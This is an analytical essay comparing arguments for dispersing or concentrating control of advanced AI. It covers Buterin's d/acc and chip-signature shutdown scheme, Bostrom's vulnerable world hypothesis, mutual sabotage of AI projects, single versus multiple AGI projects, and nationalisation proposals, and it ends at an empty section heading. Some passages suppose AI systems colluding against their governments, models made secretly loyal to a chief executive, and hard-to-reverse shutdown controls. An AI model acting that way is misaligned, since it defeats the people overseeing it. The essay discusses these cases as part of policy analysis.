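Buterin calls his position d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. He would favour those that make defence easier without handing more power to a central authority. He first set this out in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* and developed it in 2025.

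Dispersed control and better defences support each other. When people can easily defend themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland, they can live under decentralised and democratic institutions. When defence is hard, Buterin expects everyone to fight everyone until the strongest party takes over. Dispersing control without better defences would therefore be unstable, with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge. But defence under central control is also risky because, as Buterin puts it, "the center is often itself the source of risk".

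He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media have caught earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and laboratories prepare to make a vaccine from published instructions. Filtered air has already slowed the spread. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease dies out within two months. No authority has to order a lockdown or track anyone's movements.

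Similar defences against hacking and manipulation might be harder to build. Training an AI to manipulate a person is fairly straightforward, but it is much less clear how to train one to recognise manipulation and protect people from it. Buterin also takes seriously the complaint that defences could arrive too late. Some researchers expect AI to match humans within about three years and far surpass them within another three, whereas the work he had described would take decades.

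He therefore considers two ways to buy time. One is legal liability. He would place it as close as possible to the person using the AI, but would also hold companies responsible because many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause serious harm, which would give everyone with a vulnerable computer system a reason to secure it.

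If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received three signatures every week. The signatures would all come from major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured army or company. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

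Under this form of joint authority, any one of the three bodies could shut down industrial AI worldwide by withholding its signature, whereas in most such arrangements a lack of agreement prevents action. This power would help restrain governments in a dangerous race, but it would also make each body a target for bribery and threats. Buterin regards both measures as temporary because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. In the longer term he relies on the defensive technologies, and he wants public funding for open versions of them because companies often struggle to profit from products they don't control.

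### Resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect superintelligence soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and worry most about people using it for their own ends. They argue against non-proliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many parties can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licensing or a ban on open-weight models.

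They think such a policy would become harsher over time. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to reach more and more people. The policy would also create the fragility it was supposed to prevent. If most applications ran on a few models, a single flaw could expose all of them, just as computer worms spread through the many Microsoft Windows machines in the 2000s. Only researchers inside the permitted companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. And if somebody leaked or stole a model, the rest of society would be unprepared, because it had relied on nobody else having one.

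Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks and accidents. They would put control at the lowest practical level, with users and the organisations that deploy AI, before turning to developers or governments. They also want several regulators instead of one. Their approach mainly disperses the use and inspection of AI. Many of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops.

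They admit that other proposals, such as open models and competition between developers, help against concentrated power but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They don't think a compromise between the two worldviews would work, and they advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. The case for this kind of dispersal therefore depends partly on a forecast about AI, and someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept much of their reasoning and still reject these policies.

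Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts more emphasis on the powers of the state. Nuclear controls have been costly, but they could work because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. A government can also monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity from a nuclear plant. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. Each new technology with dangerous uses would then lead to similar restrictions, and the government's power over what people may build and publish would become permanent.

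Advocates of dispersing control cite the American campaign against encryption as a warning. The government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The warning about official overreach is fair, but encryption is mostly a defensive technology, so the episode can't show what would have happened with a technology that was equally useful for attack.

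In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. They are more guarded in the follow-up, where they accept that AI might upset that balance and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want the government to help these places test their systems, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. They explain that governments have done so little of this because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

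### Keeping politics out

The market-liberal argument has the narrowest target. Adam Thierer's June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute opposes nationalisation, government shareholdings and licensing of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the largest AI companies, and Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares or a portion of the profits. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

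Thierer treats competition as a way for firms to discover what works by trying it. Once officials have to decide which firms and designs deserve support, companies put their effort into pleasing the officials. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who concluded in the 1970s that the agency regulating American airlines had become so protective of existing companies that only abolishing it would help passengers. Kahn then helped the Carter administration and Congress abolish it.

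Government influence over AI also threatens free speech, because people increasingly get information from AI systems. Thierer describes two cases of political pressure on companies, neither involving AI. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of a war, and the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. A government with a similar stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about the president.

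On this view, the building and use of AI should stay in private hands, and the state should mainly refrain from taking control. Thierer accepts broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* also calls on Congress to reject federal shareholdings and to clarify the limits of the powers that agencies already have over AI companies. Clear limits matter because a government can pressure a company without owning any of it.

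Thierer describes AI as one of the most competitive industries in history, but only three American companies have a clear lead in the most capable models. Keeping the government out would not disperse those companies' power or stop them from voluntarily cooperating with the government.

### Rules that exempt the government

Supporters of dispersal often complain that safety proposals restrict companies and individuals but seldom governments. Typical proposals require people to use powerful models through a company's servers, the company to check who its customers are, and anyone publishing a model to prove first that it is safe. These measures shift control of AI from the public to a few companies, which a government can supervise much more easily. Some of these plans are presented as balancing public access against state surveillance but include nothing that would limit surveillance.

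Buterin thinks this leaves out the most dangerous users. He considers militaries the most likely culprits if a superintelligent AI ever causes a catastrophe, and he expects any government's safety law to exempt its military and the companies that work closely with it. Export controls have a similar bias, because they are based on trusting one's own side. He would rather limit everyone equally, so his chip scheme makes exemptions technically difficult. He concedes that liability does not solve the problem of armies and others who are above the law.

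The complaint applies to many proposals but not all. Amodei has called for legal limits on AI-powered surveillance, and Davidson and colleagues want government AI systems to obey the law. The complaint shows that restrictions on companies need to come with restrictions on the state, not that restrictions on companies are useless.

### Bounded decentralisation

Dispersed control needs somebody to maintain it. Chalmers makes this point against groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which want to move authority to the communities that AI affects. In the future he attributes to such activists, communities would own small, specialised models and run them on shared infrastructure. He asks who would pay for the computers, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and stop large companies from taking over the whole system. The communities lack the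 money and legal authority to do these things by voluntary agreement. It's also unclear who would belong to each community, and the people who attend its meetings may not be typical of those the technology affects.

In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw sums up Chalmers's answer as "bounded decentralisation" with explicit constitutional guardrails. Local bodies make most decisions, and a higher authority sets basic rules and handles what they can't. Chalmers takes the model from Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water for centuries. Many such arrangements failed. In those that lasted, the people who used the resource governed it, and they had several overlapping ways to catch anyone who broke the rules. Farmers in eastern Spain, for example, divide the water within each canal themselves. Disputes between canal communities go to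 the Tribunal de las Aguas, which has met every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral for at least five centuries.

For AI, this would give much of the work to existing institutions. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge them more. A hospital could buy only systems that meet a professional standard. None of this requires a new law, and a company would have to satisfy many institutions instead of a single regulator. One reader of the essay objected that such bodies may have selfish motives. Fishermen want to preserve their fishery, but taxi drivers might declare self-driving cars unsafe just to protect their jobs.

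Chalmers also accepts that adding more of these institutions would not change who builds the most powerful models. He leaves the security of those models, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to governments or agreements between them. A state that wanted to misuse AI could use those powers to do so, and a medical board has no authority over an army or an interior ministry. Bounded decentralisation therefore still needs courts and legislatures that can restrain the central authority.

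## The case for concentrating control

Even Chalmers leaves the security of the most powerful models to governments, and people who favour concentration begin their argument with those models. They fear that AI will help a few people build a weapon that could kill millions and that nobody can defend against. If such a weapon is possible, every additional holder of the technology adds to the danger, even if almost all holders are decent. This argument is about safety, unlike the democratic case for public ownership, which would apply even if AI were harmless.

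### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

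He illustrates the danger by imagining a different history of nuclear physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the imagined history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, some of the dismissed students and professors would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

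After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would still destroy many places. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, since in the pessimistic one order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three relevant features:

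- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

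The threat of punishment would not solve the problem, because some attackers don't care what happens to them. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual, and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed.

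### Preventive policing and its abuse

Bostrom concludes that general protection would require preventive policing good enough to intercept practically anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate on such matters. No country or international body can yet provide either. If even one country refused to watch its citizens, somebody there could make a pandemic that kills billions. Global governance would also help with weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, since even governments that would prefer nobody to use such weapons are tempted to use them.

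He sketches what the policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone. He calculates that covering the whole world, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

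Waiting for a clear threat before building the system might not work. Making it reliable would take years, but there might be only a few hours' warning if a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused.

A government could also use the same system against its opponents. Software that recognises somebody assembling a bomb can also recognise somebody organising a strike, and the operator decides which of the two it reports. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and writes that even on standby it would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". Global governance would create a single point of failure, because a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. Caplan likewise thinks lasting totalitarianism is much more likely in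 a world with only one country.

Bostrom suggests a safeguard in which several independent parties must all give permission before the surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information they need. This would work only while the parties remained independent, and a government with a fully informed police force would be well placed to intimidate them. Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, but does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

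The astronomer Milan Ćirković raises a different objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He proposes that totalitarianism itself creates a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Oppressive surveillance might likewise produce some of the people it is supposed to catch.

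We cannot judge the size of this effect from a character in a novel, but we can work out when it would matter. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 16,000 and stopped 99 per cent of them, 160 would get through, far fewer than the original 8,000. If it stopped only half, 8,000 would get through, the same number as without surveillance. The objection is therefore strongest against imperfect surveillance, the only kind any government has managed so far.

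Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can identify those that could destroy civilization and avoid developing them. Someone would still have to enforce that restriction, but policing a few lines of research would intrude on far fewer people than policing everyone.

### Falling costs and early enforcement

Bostrom's argument concerns technology in general. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay by someone who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its premises are that advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and that the cost of training an AI system of any given ability falls quickly.

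If costs fell by two-thirds a year, in line with the trend in computing power that Davidson and colleagues cite, matching a $480 million model such as Grok-4 would cost about $53 million after two years, $2 million after five and $73,000 after eight. At the start, a government could control the capability by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. After five years it would have to watch many medium-sized businesses, and after eight, perhaps anyone who could afford an expensive car. Late enforcement would therefore be more invasive and less effective than early enforcement.

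Spreading control among more holders also makes it more likely that one of them will cause a catastrophe. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, the yearly risk is about 3 per cent with three holders and 63 per cent with a hundred, and with five hundred a catastrophe is almost certain. On this view, deterrence cannot reduce the risk enough, because it becomes less reliable as the number of parties grows, and some of them may be terrorists.

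The formula leaves out defence, which Buterin's argument depends on. The online essay argues that decentralised defence cannot succeed, because defenders have to prepare for every weapon, while attackers need only one cheap weapon that has no defence. If a country were ready for one pandemic, an attacker could start two. Wastewater monitoring and screening of DNA orders might be enough against ordinary viruses, but not against mirror bacteria, whose reversed molecules might let them escape the immune system.

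Such a weapon would justify restricting the AI systems that could design it, but not restricting all AI. The essay largely takes this view too, and proposes letting the public use superhuman AI medical researchers if a central authority first makes sure they can't produce bioweapons.

Early enforcement would also be hard to sustain, because training costs would keep falling after the restrictions began. A government would have to either keep widening its surveillance, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict when arguing against non-proliferation, or gain so large an advantage that nobody could build a rival system. The online essay describes the second path, in which the United States and China nationalise the first companies to build superintelligence, then perhaps take over the whole AI supply chain and prevent everyone else from developing dangerous systems. Early restriction would spare citizens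 some intrusion only by giving two governments power over everyone else.

The essay's author thinks most people might do well even then. Superintelligence could create such abundance that giving everybody a comfortable life would cost the rulers a tiny fraction of their wealth, so only a few of them would need to care even slightly about others. One reader replied that people also enjoy having power over others, often more than they enjoy being kind. In this reader's view, the masses won political rights when firearms made them dangerous to their rulers, and could keep those rights only by remaining dangerous, so cheap offensive weapons would be welcome.

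The reply is convincing about rulers but much less so about weapons. Peasants with muskets had to act together to threaten a king, and could stop once he made concessions. A person with an engineered plague can act alone, and nobody can negotiate on behalf of everyone who might have one. But the essay's argument still depends on some reason to expect kindness from rulers who could ignore everyone else. North Korea, which the essay uses to show how nuclear weapons protect a weaker party from a stronger one, gives little reason to expect it, because its weapons protect the regime and do nothing for the people living under it.

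### Uranium and chips

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for controlling a dangerous technology. More than eighty years after the first one was built, only nine states have them, and no private group is known to have had one. This is partly because of treaties and partly because the materials are scarce.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make the chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. The paper also cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests, in answer to the complaint that AI has no bottleneck.

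Under their scheme, sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of the chips, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals took to arrive from several known places. If somebody had moved it to a forbidden country, it could switch itself off. Chips might also need regular authorisation to keep running.

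The comparison with uranium fails in several ways. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not, so a limit on chips that stops a terrorist today might not stop him in five years. A thief can also copy a stolen model, which he can't do with a bomb, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Finally, uranium has few civilian uses, whereas hospitals, banks and universities use AI chips, so controls on them affect much of the economy.

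A government also can't use a nuclear warhead to read people's messages, pick out the leaders of a protest or replace disobedient officials. Citizens can tolerate their government's monopoly on nuclear weapons partly because the weapons are nearly useless against them. AI would be extremely useful for all three tasks, so the nuclear precedent is little evidence of whether citizens would be safe from a state with a monopoly on AI.

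Nuclear controls also did not end the rivalry between states. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom sees this history as evidence that countries can fail for decades to cooperate against a danger they all acknowledge.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think any country could peacefully obtain a monopoly on superintelligence. Its rivals would face a dominant enemy if the attempt succeeded or an AI system outside anyone's control if it failed, so they would sabotage the project before it was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

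Sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project and might then secretly corrupt a model's training, so that it performed poorly for no apparent reason. If this failed, the state could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep their data centres vulnerable, place them far from cities, make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and let rivals inspect them.

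Great powers could each keep their own AI capability and rely on mutual sabotage rather than mutual trust. This could prevent one state from dominating the others, but it would not protect citizens from their own government. China has no reason to sabotage an American surveillance system used only on Americans, and the same is true in reverse. Two states could therefore deter each other indefinitely while both repress their own citizens.

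Deterrence might also fail to achieve its aims. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence a promising alternative to a race, because the threat of sabotage would slow all sides. But it predicts that deterrence would delay AI progress without permanently stopping it, and warns of military escalation. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and a state might have to choose between starting a war and accepting defeat. Better security against thieves would therefore make the balance between states more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recommending protection that can stop terrorists but not the most capable intelligence services.

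### The forecast of a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that nobody should want a private chief executive in command of it. He said the project need not involve formal nationalisation, since the companies might work with the government much as arms manufacturers do.

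The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that satellites would easily spot the site, that many of the best researchers it would need were Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait passively for it to succeed.

By late 2026 the US government was restricting some models and reportedly choosing who got early access to others, but competing private developers were still building them. Aschenbrenner was right to expect that the government would not leave such systems entirely to their developers. His more specific prediction has not come true, though there is still time for it to.

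### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of the two arrangements, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), covers racing, security and the concentration of power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

A single project wouldn't be racing Western competitors, so it might spend more time on safety. But teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could also slow down development if there were several projects. Competitors also have some reason to expose each other's failings and make safer products.

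Concentrating control could help or hurt in the race with China. Combining all the West's computing power might extend the American lead and allow a pause at the most dangerous moment. It might also lead China to merge its own projects or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A large government project could be slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

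One project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best security experts. It would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, but acknowledges that its researchers are not security experts.

The clearest argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to discover that somebody had given its models a secret loyalty. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not have to sell its best systems to compete. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Rules could require it to share its technology and submit to oversight, but once its leaders had enough power they might ignore those rules,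 whereas competitors would be harder to get rid of.

A single project would also make it possible for a president, a general or the project's own director to gain control of the West's most powerful AI by capturing one organisation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress accelerated sharply enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In that case, whoever had captured the project would rule more than one country.

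Whether several AI projects are safer than one depends on what the person misusing the AI wants. Someone who captures one of three equally advanced projects in order to rule the country still has to overcome the other two. But a terrorist who wants to make a plague needs only one copy of a model, and three projects give him three places to steal it. Separate projects therefore protect better against coups, but a single project might protect better against theft, so choosing between them requires judging which danger is greater.

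Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Its researchers stress that they could easily be wrong, and describe the work as a rough note. They would reconsider if a single project were the only kind that could be made secure, or if the risks from rogue AI and the spread of weapons were much greater than the risk of a dictatorship. They also doubt that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, there is room for at least two.

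### Restriction without one owner

Governments could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading without putting all advanced AI under one owner. Hendrycks and colleagues want several responsible states to have powerful AI, and would leave its development to private companies subject to mandatory testing and legal liability. They reject both nationalisation and a Manhattan Project. Their restrictions would target particular dangers, so countries could agree, for example, to prohibit the publication of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They don't expect such controls to work forever, but hope to give societies time to protect their infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

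Bostrom also suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could let only a small number of closely monitored suppliers make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does. This would concentrate control over one step in making a biological weapon, regardless of who controlled AI. It would not stop attacks by other methods, so he thinks only much stronger policing and global governance could provide general protection.

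Forethought describes a compromise within AI development itself. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep building their own models but would need permission from a central body before training a much more capable one. Forethought's later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether governments should develop AGI together.

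Someone still has to enforce any of these restrictions. A government that can disable chips in a smuggler's warehouse may also be able to disable those of a newspaper or an opposition party. Buterin designed his chip scheme to prevent this by making the same signatures cover every chip. Hendrycks and colleagues' version can be much more selective, which makes it better for stopping smugglers but also easier for a government to abuse.

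## The case that companies are the greater danger

Some writers worry more that governments will fail to acquire such powers in time than that they will abuse them. A handful of companies decide how fast to build the next AI systems and whose orders those systems will follow. Sharma and Monalisa point out in the *Indian Express* that citizens can vote out a government and challenge its laws, but they can't see inside the companies that make many of the most important decisions about AI.

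### A company that outgrows the state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems can already find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to repair them fast enough. Auditors may need it to notice fraud too subtle and fast for a person to follow. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, people might need AI surveillance and police drones to prevent murder. Eventually every army would depend on AI to defend against other countries' armies.

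This would be dangerous if the AI systems had goals of their own, since the systems running the American and Chinese armies might cooperate against both governments. Cotra thinks it would be dangerous even if the systems did exactly what their makers wanted, because there could be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI.

The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but a lead of that length matters more as research speeds up. In the sudden acceleration that Davidson considers possible, a three-month lead would equal more than two years of progress at recent rates. Rival AI systems might then be unable to defend anyone against the leader's AI, and people would have to buy protection against the leading company from that same company. Cotra imagines the public having to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model,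 to defend itself against Claude.

The company could exploit this position by making its AI secretly loyal to its chief executive and then selling it to the army and police. Cotra compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company could sell its AI to nobody and use it as a vast, superintelligent workforce to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Both dangers depend on a fast intelligence explosion, as Cotra acknowledges. They also depend on the government doing nothing while it happens. A company's data centres are on some country's territory and use its power grid. For now, the American state can overpower its AI companies, as it showed with the June order against Anthropic. It could lose that ability if officials didn't know how far ahead a company was, or if they relied on the company's systems so heavily that they couldn't switch them off.

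The obvious remedy is to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange, and that a close race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules, both of which would need an outside body to verify them:

- A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise.

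The sales rule would end exclusive access, but it conflicts with the case for restricting dangerous models. A company whose internal model could design a plague would have to sell that model to the public or stop using it. The law-following rule has no such drawback, and it would restrain a president as well as a chief executive.

### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks whether a government that decided to slow or stop the most advanced AI could still do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

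Under his plan, states would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power. To enforce this, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. They would also restrict research that made training much cheaper, and let other states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models.

The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to police than the use of a trained model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch even small clusters. Barnett counts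 any model that could help to build a more dangerous one as catastrophically dangerous.

He identifies fifteen developments that could defeat the plan and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Tampering with chip monitoring |
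| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new methods of building AI | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run and copy themselves | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of international verification; weak enforcement |

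The clearest evidence is how fast the cost of training is falling. Davidson and colleagues cite a fall of two-thirds a year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett collects. The highest is a sixtyfold fall each year. At that highest rate, a dangerous model that needed 100,000 chips today would need only ten in a little over two years. Barnett also points to chip smuggling, published research on training across scattered sites, and the companies' race to automate AI research. He accepts that nobody can say when it will be too late, and concludes that governments should act early.

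The paper gives no probabilities, and it offers only partial support for the view that companies are the main danger. Company influence is one of the fifteen developments, and Barnett considers it reversible. He expects companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own AI to win over the public. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. But governments could cause several of the other developments by stockpiling chips before a ban, hiding them in military data centres or turning inspectors away. Lobbying matters mainly because it causes delay, and a parliament that overrules the lobby a year later can't take back a model released in the meantime.

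Barnett wants governments to prepare now to preserve their power over AI companies. They could adopt location checks for chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues also propose, and make companies report what their models can do. They could perhaps also station inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Barnett draws some hope for international verification from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites. He also suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would leave small buyers dependent on a few giant cloud companies and could increase those companies' power over everyone else.

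### The case for public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, would take AI companies away from their owners. In his column of 30 October 2026, he relies largely on what the companies' own staff say. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether such people are building something that could kill everyone or inflating a financial bubble, and Ackerman doesn't trust the owners in either case.

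He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. Still, Anthropic is proposing the test for when the government could block its models.

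In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published three days later, Ackerman (2026) calls the matter a question of sovereignty. He opposes compensating the owners, whereas France paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry in the name of national security.

*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, describes how the government might use the Defense Production Act to take control of AI companies. The president would declare AI scarce or essential, which would make the government a priority customer. When the companies ran out of money and asked for a bailout, the government could set prices so low that they almost amounted to confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. Outright seizure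 would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* (1952) that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes that judges will be reluctant to intervene in a matter of national security. If they do intervene, he suggests threatening to add justices to the Court so that it abandons the precedent.

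This is a serious weakness in his plan, because *Youngstown* is one of the main precedents that restrain American presidents. A president who no longer had to respect it could take over Anthropic for the public, but could also seize other private property by declaring an emergency.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders asks whether a few billionaires should decide humanity's future with almost no democratic input. He also argues that the companies created AI by training it on other people's words and data. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would leave half of each company in private hands. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the plan, the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and promote those it considered beneficial.

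The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share this concern. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI, but they prefer a different remedy. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Under this plan, national laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

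Italy's Five Star Movement also wants state-run AI, to keep public institutions from falling under the influence of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that this confuses state ownership with technological sovereignty. A private Italian or European company could also keep data under Italian rules. For a country that depends on American suppliers, the owner's nationality may matter more than whether the owner is public.

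### The Sanders–Casar bill

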